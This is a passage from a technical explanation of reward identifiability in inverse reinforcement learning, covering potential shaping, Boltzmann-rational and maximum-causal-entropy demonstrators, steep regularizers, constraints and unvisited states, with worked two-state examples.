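With the true soft values, the formula returns the original reward. For example, it gives −0.474 + 1.948 − 0.5 × 2.948 = 0 for "go to B" in A.

An agent with the reward in the last column also leaves A 62% of the time, even though the reward seems to favor A because both actions give more there than in B. Leaving A gives 1.5 more immediate reward than staying, while staying gives only 0.5 × 2 = 1 more in future value, so leaving is again better by 0.5.

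In each column, the reward for going to B minus the reward for going to A is the same in both states (0.5, 0 and 1.5, respectively). For either action, half the difference between its reward in state B and its reward in state A is 0, 0.5 and −1. The sum of these two quantities is 0.5 in every column. The policy determines only these two relations between the four entries.

That is still enough to determine the scale of the reward, which an observer can never recover from an optimal policy. If the original reward doubled while λ stayed at 1, the agent would go to B with probability 0.731 instead of 0.622. Ng, Harada and Russell had to consider every possible environment to narrow the ambiguity to shaping and positive scaling. Here a single environment is enough to narrow it to shaping alone, if the observer knows λ.

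### The myopic reward

Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which is the soft advantage. Under this reward every soft value is zero, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. An agent that ignores future rewards would therefore act the same way, which is why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call it the myopic reward.

They also show that each equivalence class contains exactly one such reward, so an observer can use log π as a label for the class. The observer only has to estimate the policy to find it, with no further inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the observer doesn't restrict the reward, log π maximizes the likelihood of the observed actions.

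An observer who only needs to compare policies can use log π as the reward. The same paper proves that log π gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. In the example, under the original reward, an agent that starts in A earns 1 more by always going to B than by always going to A. Under log π the two returns are −0.474 × 2 = −0.948 and −0.974 × 2 = −1.948, which also differ by 1.

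The myopic reward, log π, predicts behavior incorrectly when the environment changes. Its soft values are zero whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor are, so it predicts the same action probabilities in every environment. If the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an agent with the original reward gives more weight to future rewards and goes to B with probability 0.711, while the myopic reward still predicts 0.622.

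Observing the policy for the same reward under a second discount factor, or under sufficiently different dynamics, can determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues recovered their random reward this way by adding the policy for γ = 0.25.

### Choosing one reward by convention

Since only one number per state is missing, an observer can also supply it by assumption. The usual method in econometrics, which Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar, is to choose an anchor action in each state and treat its reward as known, often zero. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeler specifies its reward in advance.

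Suppose the anchor action a₀ has the known reward c(s). Applying the theorem's formula to that action and solving for v(s) gives

v(s) = c(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[v(s')|s,a₀].

This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives c(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) at each step. It is linear and has one solution, v, from which we can compute the whole reward.

If the anchor in the example is "go to A" with a reward of zero in both states, the equation gives v(A) = v(B) = 1.948, and the recovered reward is 0.5 for "go to B" in either state. This reward fits the policy perfectly but differs from the original, which assigns 1 to "go to A" in state B. With the correct anchor rewards, 0 in A and 1 in B, the same equation recovers the original reward.

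Kang describes the anchor as a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit. That is fair in the original environment, but for predictions about a changed environment, the anchor is an assumption about the agent's actual reward and can be wrong. If the two actions swap effects, for example, the zero-anchor reward predicts that the agent will still choose "go to B" 62% of the time, whereas an agent with the original reward would choose "go to A" 62% of the time.

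*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the anchor with a more general condition that fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen distribution over actions. This average could come from data. For instance, if a separate medical dataset recorded patients' states and outcomes under the same treatment policy, and the outcomes measured the reward, the mean outcome in each state would give this average.

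### What the observer has to know

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the temperature and the whole policy, including action probabilities in states the agent seldom visits. The formula uses all of them. The temperature multiplies log π, and the discount factor and transition probabilities determine which changes to the reward count as shaping.

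The observer can't check these assumptions from the policy. By the theorem, every policy with full support has a reward that fits it perfectly, whatever λ, γ and P the observer assumes. An observer with the wrong discount factor will therefore still find such rewards, but the true one may not be among them. Suppose the observer in the example believes that γ is 0.25. The original reward is the same for both actions in each state, which requires v(B) − v(A) = 0.5/0.25 = 2. It is also 1 higher in state B than in state A for each action, which requires v(B) − v(A) = 1. No v satisfies both, so the observer's set of rewards excludes the original one.

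### General state and action spaces

The proof above takes a smallest and a largest value over finitely many states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identification result to Borel spaces, which include intervals and ordinary Euclidean space as well as finite sets. They consider T steps without discounting, and their rewards are bounded but may change from one step to the next. If an agent's reward changes from r to r + h, its soft-optimal behavior produces the same distribution over trajectories exactly when

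h_t(s,a) = ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}(s')|s,a] + n_t(s,a).

Here the potentials ψ_t are bounded functions of the state, ψ is zero after the last step, and n_t is zero with probability one along the agent's trajectories.

The new term n_t is needed because single points can have probability zero in a continuous space. For example, if a driver picks a steering angle from a continuous range, changing the reward for an angle of exactly 10 degrees has no effect, because the probability of picking that angle is zero. It doesn't matter which reward defines "probability one", because all soft-optimal policies in the same environment have positive density at every action and so give probability zero to the same sets of trajectories.

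If both rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories, the logarithms of the two policy densities agree with probability one. Subtracting them, which is again the main step of the proof, gives the equation for h, with ψ_t equal to the difference in soft values. For the converse, the shaping terms telescope and add the same constant to every policy's objective, while n_t adds nothing.

The theorem also provides a test for any proposed change h to the reward. We compute each action's advantage under the agent's policy, using h alone as the reward and leaving out entropy. The change is undetectable exactly when this advantage is zero with probability one, which means that in each state, all of the agent's available actions have the same value under h once later steps are included.

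Assuming bounded rewards excludes the setting in which Kalman first raised the problem, where costs are quadratic and unbounded. Cao and colleagues treat a one-dimensional version of it separately, with Gaussian noise and an entropy bonus. The reward is quadratic in a real-valued state and action, so it has six coefficients. The soft-optimal policy is a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state, and an observer can learn three numbers from it: the slope and intercept of the mean, and the variance. If the observer knows that the reward is quadratic, v must be quadratic too, and its three coefficients remain free.

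## How much ambiguity each kind of demonstrator leaves

An observer who knows an MCE demonstrator's policy can determine the reward except for one unknown number per state. Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves the same kind of ambiguity, while a perfect optimizer leaves far more.

### Two parts of a reward

The comparison is easier after splitting the reward into two parts. Let δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a) be the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. This is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so it is never negative, and at least one action in each state has a loss of zero. Since Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')|s,a],

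r(s,a) = V*(s) − γE[V*(s')|s,a] − δ(s,a).

Every reward therefore equals a shaping term, whose potential is the optimal value, minus a loss for each action. In the two-state example, the optimal value is 1 in A and 2 in B, and the loss is 0.5 for "go to A" and 0 for "go to B".

The two parts can vary independently. If we replace V* in the formula with any potential ψ, and use any nonnegative losses δ that are zero for at least one action in every state, then the largest value of r(s,a) + γE[ψ(s')|s,a] over the actions in s is ψ(s). This is the Bellman equation for an optimal agent, which has only one solution, so ψ is the optimal value of the new reward and δ gives its losses. We can therefore judge how much ambiguity a source of data leaves by how much it reveals about ψ and how much about δ.

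An observer who knew the optimal action values Q* could work out both parts, because V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) and the reward is r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[V*(s')|s,a]. For "go to B" in state A, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. But observers see only choices, which depend only on how the action values in a state compare with one another. Adding the same amount to every action value in a state leaves the choices unchanged, so observers can't infer anything about ψ from the policy. How much they can infer about the losses depends on the behavior model.

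### The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

A Boltzmann-rational policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − λ log Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum that normalizes the probabilities. The observer doesn't know Z(s) but can eliminate it. The most probable action in a state has the highest Q*, so λ log max π(b|s) = V*(s) − λ log Z(s), with the maximum over all actions b. Subtracting this from the first equation gives the optimal advantage,

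A*(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − λ log max π(b|s),

and the losses are δ(s,a) = −A*(s,a). The rewards that fit the policy are therefore exactly

r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')|s,a],

one for each function ψ. As with the MCE demonstrator, |S| numbers remain free, and every policy that gives all actions positive probability has a reward that fits it.

In the two-state example with λ = 1, the log probabilities are again −0.474 for going to B and −0.974 for going to A. Subtracting the larger one from both leaves 0 and −0.5, which are the advantages computed from the reward at the start. The observer could recover the original reward by choosing ψ(A) = 1 and ψ(B) = 2, but the policy is equally consistent with other choices.

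Skalse and colleagues derive the same result from a more general one. Their agent judges each action by the return it would expect if it followed a known policy π₀ afterwards, such as choosing actions at random. Its advantages average to zero under π₀, so the observer can recover them from λ log π(a|s) by subtracting its average under π₀ instead of its maximum. The reward is again ambiguous up to potential shaping. A Boltzmann-rational agent is the special case where π₀ is an optimal policy, which the observer doesn't need to know in advance because the agent's most probable actions reveal it.

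### The optimal demonstrator

Now suppose that the demonstrator takes only optimal actions and takes every optimal action with positive probability. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive. It reveals which losses are zero but not how large the others are. A reward fits the policy if some function ψ satisfies

r(s,a) + γE[ψ(s')|s,a] ≤ ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality for the actions that the demonstrator takes and strict inequality for the rest. Because each state has at least one equality, ψ is the optimal value of r. Changing one reward that satisfies these conditions into another is an optimality-preserving transformation. Potential shaping is one example, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant is another.

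If each state has only one optimal action, these conditions don't reduce the number of unknowns. The observer doesn't know the |S| values of ψ or the |S|(|A| − 1) losses, which add up to |S||A| unknowns, the number of entries in the reward. The policy shows only that the losses are positive, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would reveal each loss exactly.

The missing losses matter even if the reward will only be used in the same environment. Suppose the two-state example keeps its optimal values, but the loss from "go to A" changes to 0.1 in state A and 1 in state B. The rewards in A become 0.4 for "go to A" and 0 for "go to B", and those in B become 0.5 for "go to A" and 1 for "go to B". Going to B everywhere is still the only optimal policy, but the ranking of suboptimal policies can change. Starting from A, a policy that always switches states does better than one that always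 stays under the original reward (0.667 versus 0), but worse under the new one (0.333 versus 0.8).

Anyone choosing between imperfect policies could therefore pick the wrong one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that such a pair of rewards exists in every MDP except those with one state and two actions. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, people often use reinforcement learning algorithms that aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

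The sets of rewards left by different optimal policies are all unbounded, so we can't directly compare their volumes. One could count only the rewards between −1 and 1, as Bayesian methods with a uniform prior do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that the volumes can then differ between policies, so a uniform prior over rewards can favor some policies over others. The policies in the two-state example are also not equally likely to be optimal if we draw the four rewards independently from a standard normal distribution. Always switching is optimal with probability 0.296, and going to A everywhere and going to B everywhere are each optimal with probability 0.285. Always staying is optimal with probability only 0.134, because it requires that neither state be attractive enough to make the agent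 leave the other.

### One optimal policy or all of them

The result for optimal demonstrators depends on an assumption about ties. A maximally supportive policy contains the same information as the full set of optimal policies, because either one determines which actions are optimal in each state. A single optimal policy may contain less. If the demonstrator always goes to B, going to A may be worse or equally good. Because unused actions may also be optimal, the strict inequalities for them become weak, and the zero reward fits every policy.

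The rewards that fit no longer form an equivalence class either, because being compatible with the same behavior isn't transitive. An agent that is rewarded for nothing could go to B everywhere, like one rewarded for B, or to A everywhere, like one rewarded for A. But rewarding A and rewarding B have no optimal policy in common. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving the case out of their framework.

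A fixed rule for breaking ties restores the equivalence classes, because each reward then leads to one policy. But a class can still contain rewards with different sets of optimal policies. For example, an agent that goes to B whenever the actions are tied behaves the same under the zero reward as under a reward for being in B. Skalse and Abate show that every alternative they consider to the maximally supportive policy has this defect.

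The theorem also assumes that the policy depends on the reward only through the set of optimal actions. Otherwise, an agent indifferent between two actions could encode its whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of taking one of them. Two rewards with the same optimal actions would then lead to different policies. No one expects real agents to do this, but the theorem would be false without the assumption.

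Skalse and colleagues admit that maximal support may be a demanding assumption, but they argue that it is safe for an observer who only wants an optimal policy. If the demonstrator actually ignores some optimal actions, an observer who assumes maximal support will infer that those actions are worse than they are. The only optimal actions under the inferred reward will still be ones that the demonstrator took, and those are truly optimal. An observer who allows for ties between ignored and chosen actions can't rule out the zero reward, under which every action is optimal.

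So far the observer has known the policy in every state. If the observer sees only trajectories, the rewards in unvisited states are less constrained. Both kinds of random demonstrator eventually reach every state that any policy could reach, so the observer loses information only about rewards in unreachable states. An optimal demonstrator also avoids states that it could reach. For example, an agent that starts in B in the two-state example stays there and never shows what it would do in A. The rewards in A are still constrained, because the agent must have no reason to go there. If both actions in B have their original reward of 1, A must be worth less than 2, so both rewards in A must be below 1.

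### Ordering the demonstrators

Skalse and colleagues call a data source f no more ambiguous than another source g if any two rewards that give the same data under f also give the same data under g. Each class of rewards that give the same data under g is then a union of such classes for f, so f refines g. This holds whenever g can be computed from f, since computation can't add information about the reward. The optimal action values determine the Boltzmann-rational policy, which determines the optimal actions, so ambiguity never decreases from one to the next.

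The table lists the sources from least to most ambiguous and includes the ranking of all policies by expected return. The last column gives the number of free parameters in the two-state example, where the reward has four entries.

| What the observer knows | What it reveals about ψ | What it reveals about the losses δ | Free numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values Q* | Everything | Everything | 0 |
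| Boltzmann-rational policy | Nothing | Exact size | 2 |
| MCE policy | Nothing | Exact size | 2 |
| Ranking of all policies | Nothing | Size up to a common positive factor | 3 |
| Maximally supportive optimal policy | Nothing | Which ones are zero | 4 |
| Set of all optimal policies | Nothing | Which ones are zero | 4 |

The ranking of policies determines less about the reward than a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy does, and more than an optimal policy does. This is because a policy's expected return is ψ at the starting state minus its expected discounted total loss, and multiplying all the losses by the same positive number doesn't change which of two policies loses more. According to Skalse and Abate, a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy therefore fixes the ranking of all policies, and the remaining ambiguity is unproblematic if the behavior model is correct and the environment doesn't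 change. This is reasonable when the reward is used to choose among policies, but not when it is used to make predictions about new environments, because ψ matters there.

All of these theorems assume finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon, and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The rewards being compared share the same dynamics and discount factor. The results for the random demonstrators also hold λ fixed, and those for the maximally supportive policy need both assumptions about ties. If episodes can end, the potential of a final state must be zero.

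Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, which adds S'-redistribution to every row, so even Q* determines the reward only as an average over next states. They say that for rewards of the form r(s,a), some shaping transformations are unavailable when transitions are random, because ψ(s') varies with the outcome. Taken literally, this undercounts the ambiguity, because shaping can use the average of ψ(s') over next states, which depends only on s and a. All |S| directions of shaping therefore remain, as the theorem about soft-optimal policies implies.

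Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators reveal more about the reward than a perfect optimizer does because their mistakes become rarer as the loss in value grows. Randomness alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent choosing between two actions takes the better one 90% of the time, however much worse the other is. An observer learns which action is better but not by how much, just as with a perfect optimizer.

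Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when people compare short stretches of behavior instead of demonstrating it. If the chance of preferring one stretch follows the logit formula, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because doubling the reward doesn't change them.

### One policy read under two models

The Boltzmann-rational and MCE rows are identical because two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they give the same MCE policy. Rewards therefore fall into the same classes under both models, and an observer learns no more about a reward from seeing both policies than from seeing one. But the two models can assign different policies to the same class, so an observer may infer a different class from the same policy depending on which model they assume.

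For a given policy π, the MCE reading gives the rewards λ log π(a|s) plus a shaping term. The Boltzmann reading gives the rewards λ log π(a|s) − c(s) plus a shaping term, where

c(s) = λ log max π(b|s).

The two sets coincide if c is a shaping term, which means that some ψ satisfies c(s) = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')|s,a] for every action. Otherwise they have no reward in common, because a shared reward would make c the difference between two shaping terms, which is always a shaping term.

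Since c(s) doesn't depend on the action, the potential must have the same expected next value under every action in a state. A constant c always meets this condition, with ψ = c/(1 − γ). In the two-state example with λ = 1, the most probable action has probability 0.622 in both states, so c is −0.474 and ψ is −0.948 in both. Both readings therefore give the same set of rewards.

That agreement depends on the policy. If the agent went to B with probability 0.622 from A but 0.731 from B, then c would be −0.474 in A and −0.313 in B. One action leads to A and the other to B, so ψ would have to be equal in both states, making the shaping term constant. A constant term couldn't match c, so no reward would fit the policy under both models.

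The two-door example shows how the inferred values depend on the assumed behavior model. Neither door has a reward of its own. The actions behind the left door give rewards of 1 and 0, and both actions behind the right door give 1. The MCE agent goes right with probability 0.594, so the log odds in favor of the right door are 0.380. An observer who thinks the agent is Boltzmann-rational would conclude that going right is worth 0.380 more under optimal play, when the doors are actually worth the same.

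No choice of ψ can remove the error. Because the episode ends after the next action, ψ in the room behind each door would have to equal c there, which is log 0.731 = −0.313 on the left and log 0.5 = −0.693 on the right. But c at the start must be the same whichever door the agent chooses, which requires ψ to be equal in the two rooms, and these values again differ by 0.380. An observer who knows the rewards behind the doors will conclude that the reward for choosing the right door is 0.380 higher than for the left. An observer who knows that choosing a door gives no reward will instead add the 0.380 to both rewards behind the right door.

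An observer who mistakes a Boltzmann-rational agent for an MCE agent makes the opposite error. The agent picks each door half the time, but the observer expects it to prefer the right door, which has the higher soft value, and so concludes that the left door must pay 0.380 more to compensate.

These errors can change which policy looks optimal. Skalse and Abate note that an MCE agent may take a suboptimal action more often than an optimal one, which a Boltzmann-rational agent never does. Suppose that the left door pays 0.2. Going left is now better by 0.2 under optimal play, but the right door's soft value is still higher by 0.380, so the MCE agent goes right with probability 0.545. The Boltzmann reading takes the agent's more frequent choice to be the better one and recommends the right door. (A later section covers which mistakes about the behavior model are harmless.)

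An observer who uses the correct behavior model can recover from this without knowing ψ. Lazzati and Metelli propose that an observer who must pick one reward should average all the rewards in the class whose values and advantages stay within fixed limits. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so a policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the smallest average loss over these rewards. The limits on ψ are symmetric around zero, so the shaping terms cancel in the average. This leaves λ log π under the MCE model and λ log π − c under the Boltzmann model, which they divide by λ. For an optimal demonstrator, the unknown losses all average to the same positive number, so after a shift and a rescaling, the reward is 1 for every action the demonstrator takes and 0 for every other action.

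With the 0.2 payment, the logarithms of the agent's probabilities are −0.787 for the left door and −0.607 for the right one. The best action behind the left door adds −0.313, and either action behind the right door adds −0.693. The totals are −1.100 for going left and −1.300 for going right, so the average MCE reward correctly favors the left door by 0.2. The average Boltzmann reward subtracts the maximum in each state, so the terms behind the doors become zero and the totals are −0.180 for going left and 0 for going right.

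## Why every action must have positive probability

The shaping theorem covers only policies that give every action positive probability, because its formula contains λ log π(a|s). If an agent never takes some action, that logarithm is −∞ and no finite reward fits the formula. An MCE agent never produces such a policy, because the slope of the entropy grows without bound as an action's probability approaches zero.

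Suppose an agent with λ = 1 always takes the better of two actions, and the other is worse by 5. If it instead took the worse action once in a thousand times, its expected reward would fall by 0.005, but its entropy would rise from 0 to 0.0079, so it would do better overall. For a small probability ε, expected reward falls by 5ε and entropy rises by roughly ε log(1/ε). Because log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, it eventually exceeds 5 or any other finite loss. Every action therefore gets positive probability, and the log ratio of any two actions' probabilities is finite.

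### A penalty with a finite slope

Penalties other than negative entropy can also make an agent spread its choices across actions. The MCE agent in effect subtracts λ Σ p(a) log p(a) from its expected reward. Another agent might subtract ½‖p‖² = ½ Σ p(a)², which is also smallest when all actions are equally likely.

Take a single state with two actions, where the first is better by Δ and the agent takes it with probability p. Under the quadratic penalty the agent maximizes

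pΔ − ½p² − ½(1 − p)²,

whose slope is Δ + 1 − 2p. If Δ lies between −1 and 1, the best choice is p = (1 + Δ)/2. If Δ is above 1, the slope is positive all the way to p = 1, and the agent never takes the second action.

| Penalty | Probability of the first action, rewards (1, 0) | Probability of the first action, rewards (1, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| ½‖p‖² | 1 | 1 |
| Negative entropy, λ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.998 |

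The quadratic agent behaves identically under the rewards (1, 0) and (1, −5). In a single state, potential shaping only adds the same constant to both actions' rewards, so it can't turn one of these reward functions into the other. The agent's policy therefore doesn't identify the reward up to shaping.

The quadratic agent is still more informative than a perfect optimizer. Given three actions with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, it takes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Differences in probability equal differences in reward for the actions it takes, so an observer can conclude that the first reward is exactly 0.4 higher than the second. If the first two rewards are fixed at 1 and 0.6, the observer can conclude only that the third is at most 0.3.

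The failure also depends on the size of the reward differences. Suppose the reward for being in B in the two-state example is x and the quadratic agent is otherwise unchanged. The agent then goes to B with probability ½ + x/4 from either state until x reaches 2. At the original reward, x = 1, this probability is 0.75, and the policy identifies the reward up to shaping, just as an MCE policy would. When x is 2 or more, the agent always goes to B, so all these rewards produce the same policy.

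### Interior and boundary

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain both cases with the geometry of occupancy measures. Let μ(s,a) be the discounted visits to each state-action pair, scaled by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. An agent can't choose these numbers freely, because the visits to a state have to match the arrivals there:

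Σ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)ν(s) + γ Σ P(s|s',a') μ(s',a').

The first sum runs over actions and the second over all pairs (s',a'), and ν is the distribution of starting states. Together with μ(s,a) ≥ 0, these equations define a polytope. In the two-state example, if the agent can start in either state, the polytope is a quadrilateral. Its corners correspond to the four deterministic policies, and along each edge the agent never takes one of the actions in one of the states.

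The advantage of this description is that expected return becomes linear. The agent maximizes r·μ − f(μ), where r·μ is the sum of r(s,a)μ(s,a) over all pairs and f is the penalty written in terms of μ. If f is convex and differentiable, μ is optimal exactly when no permitted move d = μ' − μ improves the objective to first order:

(r − ∇f(μ))·d ≤ 0 for every occupancy measure μ'.

In the interior, where every μ(s,a) is positive, the agent can move slightly in any permitted direction d and also in −d. The inequality applies to both, so it must hold as an equality, and r − ∇f(μ) is perpendicular to every permitted direction.

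Shaping terms have this property. Subtracting the visit equations for μ from those for μ' removes ν, and multiplying each resulting equation by ψ(s) and adding them up gives

Σ d(s,a) [ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')|s,a]] = 0.

In the interior, these |S| equations are the only restrictions on d, so only shaping terms have this property. The rewards that fit are therefore ∇f(μ) plus a shaping term. For the entropy penalty, ∇f(μ) is λ log π(a|s), so this is a second proof of the shaping theorem.

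On the boundary, some μ(s,a) is zero, so the agent can only change how often it takes that action by taking it more. Lowering r(s,a) can't make that change an improvement, so the same behavior stays optimal however much r(s,a) is lowered. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these are the only additional rewards for which the behavior is optimal. The full set is ∇f(μ), plus shaping, minus any nonnegative amounts on the state-action pairs that never occur. With no penalty, ∇f is zero, which leaves shaping minus those nonnegative amounts, the same description we derived for an optimal demonstrator.

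The counterexample has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. An entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1 chooses the actions with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, and the gradient of the penalty is (−1.13, 0.87). Its entries differ by 2, which matches the true difference in reward. With the penalty ½‖μ‖², the agent always chooses the second action, and the gradient is (0, 1). An observer who allowed only for shaping would conclude that the second action is better by 1, when it is actually better by 2. The true reward is included among the possible rewards once the observer also allows the unused action to have a lower reward.

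### Which penalties keep the agent in the interior

They require the gradient of the penalty to become infinite at the boundary, so no finite reward can satisfy the optimality condition there. Since every reward has some optimal policy, that policy must lie in the interior. In a follow-up paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call such penalties steep.

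A strictly convex penalty isn't enough to identify the reward if it isn't also steep. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that regularization avoids degenerate solutions because each reward then has a unique optimal policy. This does rule out the constant reward as an explanation of every policy, provided the penalty is strictly convex (a penalty of zero is convex too). But, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, a unique policy for each reward doesn't imply a unique reward for each policy. For example, the penalty ½‖p‖² is strictly convex but not steep, so each reward leads to one policy, but a policy on the boundary fits rewards that differ by more than shaping.

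The name of a penalty doesn't settle whether it is steep. Tsallis entropies are a family indexed by a number q,

(1 − Σ p(a)^q)/(q − 1),

and ordinary entropy is the limit as q approaches 1. The slope at zero probability is infinite for q below 1 and finite for q above 1. The "sparse" Tsallis entropy, popular because it lets an agent ignore bad actions altogether, has q = 2. Apart from constants it is −½‖p‖², so it fails. The version with q = ½ passes. With weight 1 it gives the first action probability 0.780 for rewards (1, 0) and 0.980 for rewards (1, −5).

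In this version, bad actions also remain more common than under ordinary entropy. If one action is worse by 12, the agent takes it with probability 0.006, compared with 0.000006 under ordinary entropy with λ = 1. An observer who knows the policy exactly can infer the reward equally well in both cases, but small probabilities are hard to estimate, as we discuss later.

The same condition appears in work on fine-tuning language models. There the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the penalty is a divergence that measures how far the model has moved from a reference model π₀. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, consider penalties of the form λ Σ π₀(a) f(π(a)/π₀(a)) and ask when one can read the reward off the tuned model as

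r(a) = λ f'(π(a)/π₀(a)) + constant.

They prove that this works if π₀ gives every response positive probability and f' is invertible and undefined at zero. The obstacle is the multiplier for the constraint π(a) ≥ 0, which differs between responses and so doesn't cancel in comparisons. If no probability is zero, all the multipliers are zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence meet the conditions on f', but total variation and the chi-squared divergence don't. With a uniform reference, the chi-squared divergence is the quadratic penalty again.

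### Safety constraints

An agent can take every action and still be on the boundary of the solid. Suppose the agent must also keep the expected discounted total of some cost, such as the time a robot spends near people, within a limit. The limit cuts off part of the solid and creates a new face. If the agent's optimum lies on that face, the constraint is active, and an observer can add any positive multiple of the cost to the reward without changing the behavior. The limit already holds the agent to less of the restricted activity than its reward favors, so a larger reward for that activity has no effect.

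Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with two actions that have rewards 0 and 2, λ = 1, and a rule that the agent may take the second action at most 75% of the time. Without the rule, the agent would take it 88% of the time, so with the rule it takes it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule would calculate a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 instead of the true difference of 2. An observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. If the true difference were 1, the agent would take the second action 73.1% of the time, which is below the limit, and the observer could recover the difference exactly.

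A reward inferred without accounting for the rule gives wrong predictions when the rule changes. If someone lifts the rule, the agent will take the second action 88% of the time, but the inferred reward still predicts 75%. The error doesn't appear while the rule holds, because the constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with a lower reward for the restricted action.

They tested this in a grid of 36 cells with two restricted regions, using the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure. They then removed the restrictions and measured how much a policy trained on each inferred reward lost under the true one. When the inference ignored the restrictions, the loss was 0.29 or 0.59, depending on which cells could carry a reward. When it included them, the loss was 0.0017 if all cells could carry a reward and practically zero if only the 20 edge cells could. Limiting rewards to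 the edge cells ruled out both shaping and multiples of the costs.

### States the agent never visits

If an agent takes every action with positive probability, its trajectories eventually include every state that any policy could reach from the given starting states.

Trajectories don't constrain rewards in states the agent can't reach. Suppose the two-state example had a third state C, with two actions of its own, where the agent never starts and no action leads. The two rewards in C don't affect what the agent does in A or B, so trajectories don't give even the upper limit that applies in a state the agent could reach but avoids. An observer who needs a policy for C has to make one up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probabilities as an arbitrary convention, and any conclusions drawn by applying the reward formula to these probabilities would come from that convention.

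In their theorem for general spaces, the term n_t collects such changes, which are zero with probability one along the agent's trajectories. In the 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that two rewards differ only by shaping if they give the same action density at every state and action, including those the agent never reaches. The extra freedom therefore arises because trajectories don't reveal the action density everywhere. If the observer in the example also knew how the agent would act in C, only the usual single number for that state would remain unknown.

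Actions can be unreachable in a similar way. For continuous action spaces, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure entropy relative to a reference measure on the actions, such as length on a range of steering angles. A policy has an entropy of −∞ if it puts positive probability on a set of actions with reference measure zero. If the reference measure covers only angles from −30 to 30 degrees, no finite reward will make the agent steer at 45 degrees, so the reward there cannot be inferred from its behavior. Similarly, a language model tuned with a Kullback–Leibler penalty never gives a response that has zero probability under its reference model.

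### Never taken or not yet seen

With finite data, an observer can record a frequency of zero for an action whose true probability is positive. With rewards (1, −5) and λ = 1, the MCE agent takes the second action with probability 0.0025, so there is a 78% chance that it never takes that action in 100 choices. The observed frequency is then 0, its logarithm is −∞, and the estimated difference in reward is infinite, although the true difference is 6.

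From those 100 choices, an observer can infer only that the difference in reward is at least 3.5, because the 95% upper confidence limit for the unseen action's probability is about 0.03. The quadratic agent's choices also give only a bound, but with the MCE agent more data helps. In 10,000 choices, the MCE agent would take that action about 25 times, enough for a rough estimate of the difference, whereas the quadratic agent would never take it.

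The steepness that guarantees identification also causes trouble when an action's probability is estimated as zero only because the action was never observed. If a state-action pair is missing from the data, the estimated occupancy measure lies on the boundary, where no finite reward makes an MCE agent's behavior match it. A fitting procedure can then keep improving by pushing the reward of the unseen action toward −∞. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prevent this in their finite-sample analysis by bounding the reward weights. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related problem for the method of Wang and colleagues, which fits a model to pairs of responses where a person preferred one over the other. As the model's probability for the rejected response goes to zero, the loss on that pair approaches its minimum whatever the reference model is. A single comparison can therefore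 drive the implied difference in reward toward infinity.

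## When the dynamics allow a state-only reward to be recovered

A soft-optimal policy leaves one number per state undetermined. An observer can also try to determine these numbers by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, as it does in the two-state example. Whether this assumption determines the reward up to a constant depends on the transition probabilities, and in many environments it does.

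### Turning the assumption into equations

Every reward that fits the policy has the form r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] for some function v. If the reward is state-only, the right-hand side has to be the same for every action in a state. Setting it equal for two actions a and b cancels v(s) and leaves

λ log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ { E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] }.

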